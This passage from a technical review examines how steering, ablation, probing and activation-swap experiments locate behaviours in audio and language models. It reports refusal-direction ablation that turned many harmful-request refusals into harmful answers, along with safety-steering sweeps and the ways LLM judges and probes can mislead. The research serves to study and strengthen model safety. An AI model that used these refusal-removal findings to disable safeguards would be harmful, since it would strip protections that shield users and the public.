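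So the router scores contain a good deal of information about safety, even though steering them barely changed the outcome. Routing may have little influence over refusal, or the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction. They provide some evidence for the second explanation, since the experts they chose to steer had almost no relation to the scores the probe relied on most.

### How the choice of direction and strength biases a comparison

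If an edit to one stage works when that stage's inputs are identical to those of an unsteered run, the edit must be acting in that stage or through what happens after it. This is a strong result, and in a system with separate calls it is easy to obtain by freezing the intermediate text. A failed edit is a much weaker result, because a different direction or strength might have worked.

Baroudi and colleagues searched over combinations of layer and steering strength in the language model of Qwen2-Audio. The middle layers, 10 to 16, worked best, and deeper layers needed smaller strengths. Steering a deep layer too strongly could stop the model from doing the task at all. Comparing layers at a single strength would therefore underrate those that needed a stronger or weaker push.

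The choice of token positions can matter just as much. Their word error rate on a standard English test was 14.90% with the vector on text positions only and 8.35% with it on both text and audio positions. In the language-model condition of *SALSA*, Yegorova and colleagues steered only what they call the audio-conditioned states. If those states exclude the text positions, the comparison may understate what steering the language model could do.

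The earthquake study used the same strength in both calls, but that may not make the comparison fair. Zhou chose the strength because it worked on emotional photographs without ruining the model's ability to classify them. At twice that strength, accuracy on the photographs fell from 0.611 to 0.339. The reasoning call may have a different limit. At the chosen strength, the steering vector was only about 7% as long as the states Zhou measured on photographs, and the reasoning call might have tolerated or needed a stronger one.

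Counting changed postings can miss a steering effect that is slightly too weak to change them. Suppose that in the reasoning call the log-probability of Red is 3 below that of Green for most of the missed buildings. A vector that raises Red by 2 relative to Green changes none of those postings, and one that raises it by 4 changes all of them, so the reasoning stage would look irrelevant at the first strength and decisive at the second. Zhou's statement that perception accounts for 94.4% of the effect therefore applies to one strength and is not a measure of perception's share of the decision. Reporting how far the probability of Red moved in the reasoning-only run would show whether the vector had no effect there or one too small to change the postings.

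The effect also depends on the form of the edit. Zhou identified 256 neurons the model needed to recognise fear in photographs. Switching them off reduced that ability, but when they were switched off or amplified in the earthquake system, it caught only one more unsafe building. If Zhou had tested only those neurons, the results would have suggested that fear does not influence the postings at any stage.

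A fairer test of reasoning would use a vector from the reasoning call. Zhou recorded the model's states at the point of decision for 200 training cases to find neurons that distinguish Red buildings from the others. The difference between the two groups' mean states would give a vector suited to the reasoning call's input, as the photographs did for perception. Even if this vector increased recall, it may only have raised the score of the word "Unsafe" for every building, since it comes from just before the output. That would have the same effect as lowering the threshold. The false alarms among the other 28 buildings would show whether this had happened.

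## Removing or swapping a signal at one site at a time

Zhou froze the intermediate text in the earthquake system, but an audio model that answers a spoken request in a single call produces no such text. Experimenters can still compare sites by altering one per run and letting the change propagate through the rest of the network. Foo and Lee did this in September 2026 to measure which sites the refusal margin depends on in five audio language models. They did not release the directions or the prompts.

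### Refusal in five audio language models

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three standard text benchmarks and used a speech synthesiser to record them in one voice. Each recording has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware is paired with a question about how incident responders contain it.

At each site they ablated the difference-of-means direction for the two groups and recorded the change in the refusal margin. Inside the language model they computed the direction at the last position of the prompt, where the model scores its first output token, but removed it at every position. The adapter, which they call the projector, has no such position, so there they computed the direction from an average over each clip's audio frames.

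A direction computed this way might reflect particular topics. To check for this, the researchers fitted it on ten categories and tested it on the other four (drugs, cybercrime, biological and chemical harms, and fraud), which contain 238 pairs. In a second version, they held out one category at a time. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers.

| Site and edit | Change in margin, four categories held out | Change in margin, one category held out at a time |
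|---|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 | not run |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | not run |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Random directions moved the margin by no more than 0.02 at any of these sites. The edit at layer 16 lowered the average margin on the held-out harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25. At 6.85, the refusal openers are together over 900 times as likely as the compliance openers, and at −0.25 they are slightly less likely. In a separate test on only 16 clips, setting the encoder's entire output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7.

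### Why the projector and encoder results are compatible

Zeroing the encoder has a large effect because it deletes the request. Removing one direction at the projector has no effect, even though all the audio passes through the projector, because this edit leaves nearly all of the request in place, including, presumably, the words. Whether a request is harmful depends on how its words combine, and the language model may do most of that combining. By layer 16 it has gathered much of the result into a single direction, and removing that direction has a large effect.

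A test with written prompts supports this account. Foo and Lee gave the language model the same requests as text and computed a new direction from those runs. Ablating this direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of ablating the direction computed from audio. The audio direction worked less well on text, at 73%. The transfer doesn't depend entirely on shared wording, since the effect on paraphrased recordings was 75% as large as on the originals. But Foo and Lee do not rule out a harmfulness signal in the audio stages that is spread over many directions, tied to particular moments of the recording, or nonlinear.

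The −4.7 for the encoder is smaller in magnitude than the −7.10 for layer 16, but this does not show that the encoder is less important. Zeroing the encoder removes the request rather than replacing it with a harmless one, and a model that cannot make out a recording may well begin its reply with "I" or "Sorry", which are both on the list of refusal openers. Zeros may also be unlike anything the encoder normally produces. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that determine what an ablation shows, and raises the question of how much effect any disturbance of the same size would have had. Foo and Lee do not report how zeroing the encoder compares with such a disturbance.

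The effect at layer 8 is small for a similar reason to the effect at the projector. The words are still in the residual stream, so later layers can detect from them that the request is harmful. Like Boman's sensitivities, the effects at layers 16 and 17 are not shares of a total. They add up to −16.29, more than twice the original margin, because layer 17 receives layer 16's output and the two edits remove much of the same signal.

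Foo and Lee also recorded each request's component along the layer-16 direction, ablated it, and then added the recorded value back, which recovered 95% of the lost margin. A high figure was expected because this procedure nearly undoes the edit, but the result does show that the rescaling they apply after ablation did not cause the effect.

### How much of the effect concerns harm, and how much reaches the answer

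The harmful requests are ordinary commands, but Foo and Lee generated their harmless partners from templates, so the direction may partly separate natural phrasing from templated phrasing. When they recomputed it with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which was still much larger than the effect of −0.03 at layer 8. They also fitted eight directions to separate harmless prompts from other harmless prompts. These moved the margin by 0.47 on average, but one of them moved it by 1.89, slightly more than the direction from natural prompts did. Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" because the evidence that the margin depends on the middle and late layers is much better than the evidence about how much of that dependence concerns harmful content.

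The margin also covers only the first token, so the researchers had the models generate full answers and used a classifier to judge them.

| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

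Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins. Subtracting the change leaves about 5.4 and 2.2, so both would still favour a refusal opener. This is only a rough explanation, because the two columns come from separate runs. The sign of the margin also doesn't determine the rest of the response. It agreed with the judgement of the full text for only 70% of Qwen2.5-Omni's ablated outputs.

Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral initially refused 68% and 60% of the harmful requests, below the 70% minimum Foo and Lee had set in advance. Foo and Lee also derived the Audio Flamingo 3 direction from the same 41 prompts they tested it on, so its −4.22 is not comparable with the other figures.

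As in Qwen2.5-Omni, edits at the audio interface did little in Voxtral (a change of −0.004), Ultravox (+0.40) and DeSTA2.5 (−0.07). The DeSTA2.5 result is weak evidence about the audio route, because that model also receives a transcript from a speech recogniser and would still have the words if the interface carried nothing. All the recordings in the study are synthetic, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for human speakers.

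### What a null result can mean

The result of −0.013 at the projector may justify ruling out that site for intervention, depending on why the edit did nothing.

**The model does not use the signal.** In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. Depth is the number of open brackets, so in the string ([{}]) the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Choosing the right closing bracket requires knowing which bracket opened last, and depth doesn't provide that information. A probe recovered depth moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not hurt the models' performance on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated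 pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

The null result supports only the claim that the models do not need these directions from the ablated site onward. A further experiment in the appendix suggests that they do use the encoded information earlier. Removing directions found by the probes from the vectors that attention uses to match positions reduced attention to the correct opener by between 0.78 and 0.89. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has found the opener. If the ablation took place there too, as the description suggests, it came too late to affect the step that uses those directions. Similarly, removing a in the toy network had no effect once layer 2 had copied it into b.

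**The edit removed the wrong direction.** Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, so that its state is (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). A network that relies on the second copy will perform the same, even if it needs y for the task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this example to explain results from small models trained on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Jiang ablated the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, and the new probe did as well as the original. In one model, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

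Jiang then kept removing directions and retraining the probe until it did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. On parity and a permutation-tracking task, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten model-task combinations, whereas removing as many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% on parity, compared with less than 3% for random directions, although in most of those runs the probe still did better than chance at the end.

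In one run, however, on a small Mamba model (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention), removing 23 directions was enough to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, and the model still solved the task. This is far better evidence that a model does not need a signal at a site than a single failed ablation. It is still not conclusive, because the information could survive in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

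By this standard, the projector result is weak evidence. Foo and Lee removed at most 16 directions there, namely the difference of means and the 15 others along which the harmful recordings varied most. Those 15 could reflect almost any difference between recordings. Jiang's models had only 128 dimensions, yet on parity and permutations it took removing more than 60 directions on average to hide the signal or reach the limit. Foo and Lee trained probes only inside the language model, so their results don't show whether harmfulness was readable at the projector before or after the edit.

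**Most of the edit disappears before the next stage.** Foo and Lee also ablated a direction inside the audio encoder, again without changing the margin. The encoder ends by normalising its states and pooling neighbouring frames, and only 2–3% of the edit survived these steps. Averaging can cause this loss because it cancels any change that raises one frame and lowers the next by the same amount. Foo and Lee rightly treat this null result as uninformative. Their null result at the projector does not have the same problem, because they made that edit after the pooling, on the vectors that go into the language model.

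**Later layers may compensate.** Removing the fitted direction at layer 8 alone changed the margin by −0.10, but removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed it by −6.01, or 85% of the layer-16 effect in the same run. The later layers may have restored the signal after the edit at layer 8. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work in which backup components did this when the main ones were removed. But the joint run included layer 14, which accounts for −2.51 by itself, and layer 15, which has one of the largest single-layer effects, so the result could come mostly from those two. A joint run that stopped at layer 13 would have been a better test of compensation.

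**The edit never reaches the pathway.** In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) studied Alpamayo-R1, which writes a short explanation of the scene and its intended manoeuvre before a separate decoder generates the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Their edit increased attention to the vehicle ahead by adding up to 4 to the attention scores of the image tokens that show it. Attention exponentiates its scores, so adding 4 multiplies a token's weight by about 55 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Tokens that received 1% of the attention would then receive about 36%.

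On 50 simulated lane changes, the strongest setting moved the path by 17 cm on average, and by up to 140 cm sideways. The written explanation never changed, and raising the randomness of the text generation made no difference. These results could suggest that the model's reasoning is robust to such disturbances but its path planning is not.

Prasad and colleagues had, however, logged every attention call, including its phase and whether the edit had taken effect. This exposure audit showed no altered calls while the explanation was being written. The edit worked by changing the attention mask, a table of numbers that the network adds to its attention scores. The path decoder uses such a table, but the software that generates the text computes attention with a faster routine that doesn't take one. When there was no mask to edit, the code left the input unchanged and continued, as Prasad and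 colleagues had designed it to do. They now describe the unchanged text as a lack of exposure, and it is unknown whether an edit that reached the explanation would change it. Someone monitoring only the explanations would not have noticed that the edit had affected the path.

They also checked that the change in the path came from the edit and not from randomness in the decoder. They compared runs with identical random seeds, in which a bias of zero reproduced the original path exactly. This control was needed because two unedited runs with different seeds differed by 3.23 m on average, about 30 times the effect of the edit in the same scenes. They did not try directing attention to another part of the image, so the path may respond to any such change in attention, whether or not it concerns the vehicle ahead.

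A null result is easier to trust when another edit at the same site has an effect. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tried to steer a language model trained to play tic-tac-toe. The model uses the numbers 1 to 9 for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's moves, and a probe identifies whose turn it is with perfect accuracy. Adding the direction for X's or O's turn did not make the model switch from one range to the other at any of six layers. Very large random vectors of matched size disrupted its output, so the edits were at least reaching the computation.

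### Swapping in the state from another board

Swapping a signal can succeed at a site where removing it fails, even when both edits reach their target. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some systems, swapping any one component flips the output, but removing any one does not. Suppose the refusal margin is the sum of two components, each −½ for a harmless request and +1 for a harmful one. Removing one component from the harmless request raises its margin from −1 to −½, and the model still complies. Replacing one component with its value from the harmful request raises the margin to +½, and the model refuses. Either component is enough to cause refusal, but neither is necessary. Jiang found a similar mismatch in a pretrained Mamba model, where swapping the state at layer 22 recovered 97.5% of the effect on parity, although deleting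 any single direction there changed almost nothing.

Nagar and Tan also used swaps. They built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board has a single best move, and the best moves differ within each pair. They then gave the model one board and, at a single layer, replaced its state at the answer position with the state recorded when the model was given the other board.

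| Intervention | Other board's best move chosen, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Swap at layers 13, 17 or 21 | No change in behaviour |
| Swap at layer 25 of 28 | 66 |

Nagar and Tan conclude that the decision lies in the late layers. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they changed only the answer position. After a swap at layer 21, the later layers can still read the original board from the earlier tokens, just as they could reread the corrupted names in *Deneb-Vritra*. The information that determines the move must therefore reach the answer position between layers 21 and 25. The model could have worked out the move much earlier, at the tokens that describe the board, and copied it to the answer position in those layers. It is also not very surprising that a state swapped in with three layers left leads to the other board's move. Han and colleagues discounted their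 own swaps just before a name for the same reason.

As a control, Nagar and Tan swapped in states from unrelated boards to check that the effect depended on the board, and they report a figure of 12 out of 100. They describe this figure in one place as how often the prediction changed and in another as how often the unrelated board's move transferred. The result is puzzling because, if the state at layer 25 simply held a chosen move, we would expect an unrelated board's move to transfer about as often as a paired board's. Either the state holds something less complete than a move, or the figure is not a count of transferred moves.

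### Influence before the final token

Removing a signal at the answer position can fail because the relevant computation happened at earlier tokens. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied audio models that listen to someone describe a picture and then label the speaker cognitively healthy or cognitively impaired. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons in the language model's MLPs that fired more often for one group than for the other. In three of the five models reliable enough to test, this shifted the decisions far more than switching off random neurons in the same layers. In Kimi-Audio, switching off one set of neurons changed 88% of correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

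The researchers then switched the neurons off at only some positions in the prompt for two of the models. The table shows the change in the probability of "impaired". The signs differ because the neurons in Kimi-Audio favour "healthy" and those in MiniCPM-o-4.5 favour "impaired".

| Positions with the neurons off | Kimi-Audio, lettered options | Kimi-Audio, numbered options | MiniCPM-o-4.5, lettered options | MiniCPM-o-4.5, numbered options |
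|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the last | +0.252 | +0.223 | −0.217 | −0.135 |
| Last only | +0.014 | −0.005 | +0.009 | +0.009 |
| Recording | +0.038 | +0.041 | −0.100 | −0.085 |
| Question and options | +0.166 | +0.135 | −0.112 | −0.036 |

Switching the neurons off at the last position did almost nothing, while switching them off everywhere else had nearly the full effect. This is compatible with the tic-tac-toe result because the interventions differed. Zhao and colleagues removed the output of selected neurons, mostly in layers before the answer becomes readable at the last position. Nagar and Tan replaced the whole state there, including everything attention had already brought in from earlier tokens.

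The effect of these neurons resembles the shift in criterion that Zhou found in the earthquake system. For the four sets with the strongest effects, adding one constant to every speaker's score accounts for 61–91% of the squared change, and the ranking of speakers by impairment stays largely the same. Another set in Kimi-Audio had about a fifth of its effect at positions before the recording, so that part of the effect cannot depend on anything the speaker said.

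Neurons that the researchers selected using only speech also shifted the model's decisions when it received only written transcripts. Like the refusal direction's transfer from text to audio, this suggests that much of the control lies in parts of the language model that speech and text share.

The most influential positions in the prompt depended on whether the options were labeled with letters or numbers. With letters, the question and options after the recording had the largest effect of any part of the prompt. With numbers, their effect fell by two-thirds in MiniCPM-o-4.5, to below that of the recording itself, and in both models Zhao and colleagues could not reliably distinguish it from the effect of random neurons. An engineer who chose where to intervene using the lettered version could pick the wrong part of the prompt for the numbered one.

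## Where a signal can be read and where steering works

Testing 22 candidate layers of a language model at five steering strengths takes 110 runs over the test prompts for each behaviour, and someone has to judge the answers. Training probes takes much less work, because a single pass over labelled examples yields the model's internal states at every layer. A common shortcut is therefore to train a probe at each layer and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate.

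The shortcut can fail because a probe's accuracy at a layer depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, while the effect of steering there depends on what later layers do with the edited state. In the toy network, harmfulness can still be read from *a* after layer 2, but changing *a* at that point cannot alter the refusal. In real models, a layer where probes are accurate may also be one where steering works. However, *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 for its probe accuracy and found that steering a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, although steering a range of layers did.

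### Emotion in three omni-modal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut on three models that accept text, audio and images. They used 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions and three kinds of input. At each layer, they averaged the model's state over all token positions and trained linear probes to identify the emotion. They compared layers by how well probes trained on audio or images recognised emotion in text. These probes were right about 56% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

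To steer, they computed a difference of means at each layer between emotional and neutral samples. They removed its components along the two directions in which the samples varied most, scaled the result to a unit vector v, and applied

h ← h + 0.12 ‖h‖ v

so that the push was always 12% of the state's current length. Without this scaling, a push of fixed length would be relatively weaker at layers where the states are longer. Random directions of the same size served as controls. A separate classifier rated the emotion of the generated text, and the steering effect is the change in the probability it gave to the target emotion.

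The table shows where each curve peaked. Layers count from 0, and the figures in brackets give depth as a fraction of the network.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

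The peaks are at least seven layers apart in every model, but the correlations are all positive, so layers with better probes tended to be better places to steer. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart as a separation. All three models met only the second criterion.

The distance between peaks can be misleading when one of the curves is nearly flat at the top. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, where steering worked best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found a similar plateau in three models working on text. A layer a little under halfway through each network scored within 0.004 of the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With differences this small, which layer scores best may be mostly luck.

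Wang and colleagues call the band from 0.48 to 0.74 of depth, which contains all three steering peaks, an architectural invariant. But the claim rests on only three models, and three peaks at random depths would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The MiniCPM peak is also doubtful, because steering hardly worked in that model. Pushing towards joy at four layers, including two on either side of the supposed peak, raised the probability of joy by 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122.

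### The 26-fold figure

The paper's headline result is that steering Qwen2.5-Omni at the layer with the best probe is about 26 times weaker than steering it in the middle-to-late layers. The 26-fold figure comes from the first and last rows of this table, which are based on 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
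| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The comparison changes both the number of steered layers and their position. With one layer in each condition, layer 18 did about seven times as well as layer 27, and its interval includes zero. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the 26-fold gap to position. In probability terms, though, moving the edit from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for 0.131 of the 0.528 difference, and steering three more layers accounts for the other 0.397. The ratio is also very unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about four.

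Steering four late layers would have been a fairer test of position. Wang and colleagues did try 12 pairs of layers, including a pair at the end of the network, and report that the strongest pairs were in the middle-to-late range. This supports their view that position matters, but it doesn't justify the figure of 26.

Their full sweep is better evidence. They steered each of the 28 layers alone, for three emotions at two strengths, and generated 16,800 texts. At the higher strength, joy peaked at layer 18 (a rise of 0.194), anger at layer 17 (0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (0.040), while the effects were close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. In this like-for-like comparison, steering the best single layer raises the probability of joy by about 0.19 and steering the layer with the best probe barely raises it, which is reason enough not to steer joy at layer 27 with this vector. The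 case is much weaker for sadness, which had a second peak at layer 5 at the lower strength.

The measured size of these effects also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.5 rated the texts from 150 prompts, steering four layers raised the joy rating by 0.246, less than half the original figure, and the sadness and anger ratings by only about 0.02 each.

### Why the last layer failed, and where it works

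Wang and colleagues use the logit lens to explain the failure at layer 27. The word for the target emotion ranks low until layer 23, where it jumps to the top, and they argue that a later edit comes too late to change the choice of word. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the formula in *MetaSteer* shows that a large enough push in the right direction can change the next token even at the last layer. The direction is more likely to be the problem. It came from states averaged over whole emotional inputs, and a vector that distinguishes joyful inputs need not raise the scores of joyful words.

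Steering the final layer had a very different effect in Srivastav's *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which changed the language that two small models wrote in. In Qwen3.5-2B, steering the last of 24 layers from English towards Chinese made nearly all the output Chinese at every strength above zero. Srivastav warns that steering this layer tends to make the output collapse into repetition, but at a low strength the output was 98% Chinese with little repetition. The direction also mattered, since a strong push along the language direction at layer 18 gave 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% for a push of equal length in a random direction.

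The best layers depended on the language pair. Within the same model, English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, English to Spanish at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and Spanish to English at layers 12 to 17. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, English to Chinese worked as early as layers 4 to 6. Several of these ranges are well outside the band that Wang and colleagues found for emotion, so that band may not apply to refusal.

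### The best direction for reading is a different direction

Even at a single layer, the direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for steering. Suppose the average harmful state differs from the average harmless one by 1 in the first coordinate and by 3 in the second. Within each group, the coordinates vary independently, with a variance of 0.1 in the first and 9 in the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (10, 0.33), so it relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. The difference of means, (1, 3), lies mostly along the second. If later layers respond to the second coordinate, steering along the probe's direction will barely affect them, even though the probe's output will change greatly.

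Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from near the best probe direction to the difference of means. To compare them fairly, they scaled each one to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that probed best was. A layer can therefore look useless for steering because the experimenter steered with the probe's direction.

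LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026) reports that probes on a speech-generating model gave a clear and repeatable ordering, but that steering with the resulting directions destroyed the output at every strength tested.

### Speech recognition: large probe shifts and small gains

Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. If an encoder's states reveal which group a speaker belongs to, shifting those states towards the group the model transcribes more accurately might reduce the errors. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried this in the encoders of Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. They added either a difference of means or a probe direction to the states at every time step in one layer.

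The probes identified speakers' sex very well and their accent and age less well, though better than chance. After a broad search, Bourrel and colleagues selected 22 settings to run again. The error rate fell in 18 of them, but only nine had 95% intervals for the change entirely below zero, and no reduction reached 0.7 percentage points. The table shows four of these runs. The second column gives the share of recordings that a probe assigned to the target group just after the edit, and the last column gives the original difference in error rate between the two groups.

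| Encoder and shift | Assigned to target group | Change in word error rate (points) | Original gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 5.52% → 99.87% | −0.237 | 0.764 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.87% → 98.48% | −0.440 | 9.871 |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 2.78% → 47.22% | −0.684 | 8.662 |
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 8.09% → 99.87% | +0.118 | 3.545 |

In the Wav2Vec2 run, the probe's classification changed for nearly every recording, and the recogniser made slightly more errors. The increase may be due to chance, since errors fell in about 14% of the resampled datasets, but there is no sign of the improvement that the probe results would suggest. The largest reduction in errors came from the run with the smallest probe shift, and it closed only 8% of the gap, on just 36 recordings.

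The fading of the edit explains part of the Wav2Vec2 result. By the encoder's last layer, the probe assigned 40.56% of the steered recordings to the target group, compared with 39.67% of the unsteered ones. The Whisper edit persisted, with 96.53% still assigned to the target group at the end, but it reduced the error rate by only 0.237 points. That would be almost a third of Whisper's small gap between men and women. The reduction is hard to interpret because Bourrel and colleagues chose settings that looked promising and didn't systematically test random directions of equal size.

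These results matter for safety steering because an engineer who monitors it with a probe could make the same mistake. The engineer might push a model's state towards "harmful request recognised", see the probe detect that state on every prompt, and conclude that the model will now refuse, although only checking the model's answers can confirm this.

### When the two rankings agree

Choosing the steering layer by probe performance did work for one of the speech models, HuBERT. On the shift from teens to forties, steering tended to reduce errors more at layers with better probes (rank correlation 0.64), and the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering. For Whisper on the shift from male to female, the correlation was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering.

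The HuBERT result depended on which age groups the probe distinguished. A probe that distinguished all five age groups did best at layer 8, while one that distinguished only the two groups involved in the shift did best at layer 13. If Bourrel and colleagues had chosen a layer with the five-group probe, they would have been four layers away from the best steering layer instead of one.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, provide broader evidence for choosing layers by readability. They studied five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three language models answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 22 layers, they measured how well the steering direction separated the two groups of training examples. Steering at the layer with the clearest separation achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the layer where steering worked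 best, and trying the top three layers by separation raised this to 97%.

This need not contradict the emotion study, because the measurements differ. Hundia and colleagues measured separation at the answer letter, along the same vector they steered with, and steered one token earlier. Wang and colleagues averaged the state over the whole input and tested whether probes trained on sounds and pictures also worked on text. A measurement closer to the intended edit is probably a better guide to where to steer. How far such low-compute measurements can replace a sweep is a separate question.

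### Two safety sweeps that disagree

Neither emotion nor accent is refusal. Two sweeps of safety steering come closer, and they seem to give opposite advice.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAM-Steer, a method for prompts that involve several kinds of harm at once. It estimates the risk of each kind from the model's state, combines the corresponding safety directions, and rotates the state towards the combined direction. On Qwen3-8B, steering at any of the tested layers raised the average share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely.

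In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their method has one steering direction for each of 20 safety principles and adds a direction only when the model's current state looks more unsafe than safe on that principle. They tested steering at layers 7, 14, 21 and 27 in two 28-layer models. Steering at the last layer worked best or tied for best in both models, while steering at layer 7 made the smaller one slightly less safe.

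| | CAM-Steer | *Chain of Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the sweep | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B |
| Harmful prompts per layer | 1,400 | 20 |
| Unsafe without steering | 14% | 60% (1.5B), 80% (7B) |
| Form of the edit | Rotation, by up to 150° | Addition of twice the state's length for each active direction |
| When it applies | Once, at the last token of the prompt | Once, at the end of the prompt |

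Without steering, the smaller model was unsafe on 12 of 20 prompts. Steering at layer 7 raised that to 13, which is only weak evidence of harm. There is stronger evidence that steering at the last layer helps, since it reduced the count from 12 to 3 in the smaller model and from 16 to 8 in the larger one.

**Strength.** Li and colleagues tested six steering strengths at the last layer and used the best one to compare layers, which may underrate layers that need a different strength. At the last layer, weaker pushes did little and a slightly stronger one lost part of the benefit. A single active direction moves the state by twice the state's own length, which is about 17 times the relative shift in the emotion study.

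CAM-Steer's edits are just as drastic. If z is the state scaled to length 1 and d is the combined safety direction at right angles to it, rotation by an angle θ gives

h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

At 150°, the limit for six of the seven harm categories in Qwen3-8B, the result is −0.87z + 0.5d, times the original length, so the edit nearly reverses the state. A rotation this large might block harmful answers at many layers by disrupting whatever the model was about to do. Wang, Huang and colleagues do not report random rotations of the same size for their sweep.

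Their other experiments show that the form of the edit matters even at a single layer. At layer 10 of Qwen3-8B, the model handled 86.4% of harmful prompts safely without steering and 93.8% with the full rotation. Keeping the same directions and angles but only adding the safety component, without reversing the rest of the state, gave 87.4%. A larger addition that moved the state as far as the rotation did gave 92.2%. With only the weaker addition, layer 10 would have looked like a poor place to steer.

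**Token position.** Both methods edit the model once, before it starts to answer, but the layer determines how far the edit reaches. After an edit at layer 10, attention in the later layers can read the changed state as the model writes each new token. No layer can read an edit to the last layer's output, so it can directly change only the first token, and the rest of the answer changes only because it follows a different opening. If Li and colleagues' code matches their description, nearly all their best results come from altering that first token. This may be a useful way to make these models safer, but the results are weak evidence about where they recognise danger.

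Repeating the edit did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues also applied it to the first two, four or eight generated tokens, the benefit in the smaller model shrank and then became a small harm. In the emotion study, the researchers steered throughout the answer, but much more weakly. A layer that works for one of these schedules may not work for the other.

Both studies rely on a language model to judge safety, and broken text can pass as safe. Steering the first eight tokens in the larger of Li and colleagues' models appeared to be their most effective setting until they read the output and found it repetitive or off topic. A sweep that counts only harmful answers would favour any layer where the edit ruins the text. CAM-Steer left Qwen3-8B's scores on ordinary tasks unchanged because none of those prompts triggered the edit, so the scores don't show how the edit affects answer quality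 when it is active.

**Model.** Qwen3-8B already handled most harmful prompts safely, whereas the two reasoning models failed on most of theirs. If a model already refuses readily, edits at many points in it may trigger a refusal. Nobody has tested this by running both edits on the same model and prompts, with the strength tuned separately at each layer.

Neither sweep includes probe accuracy for each layer, so the results can't show whether the shortcut would have chosen a good layer for safety. Wang, Dang and colleagues mention a preliminary safety experiment in which middle-to-late layers did better than the layer with the best probe, but give no figures.

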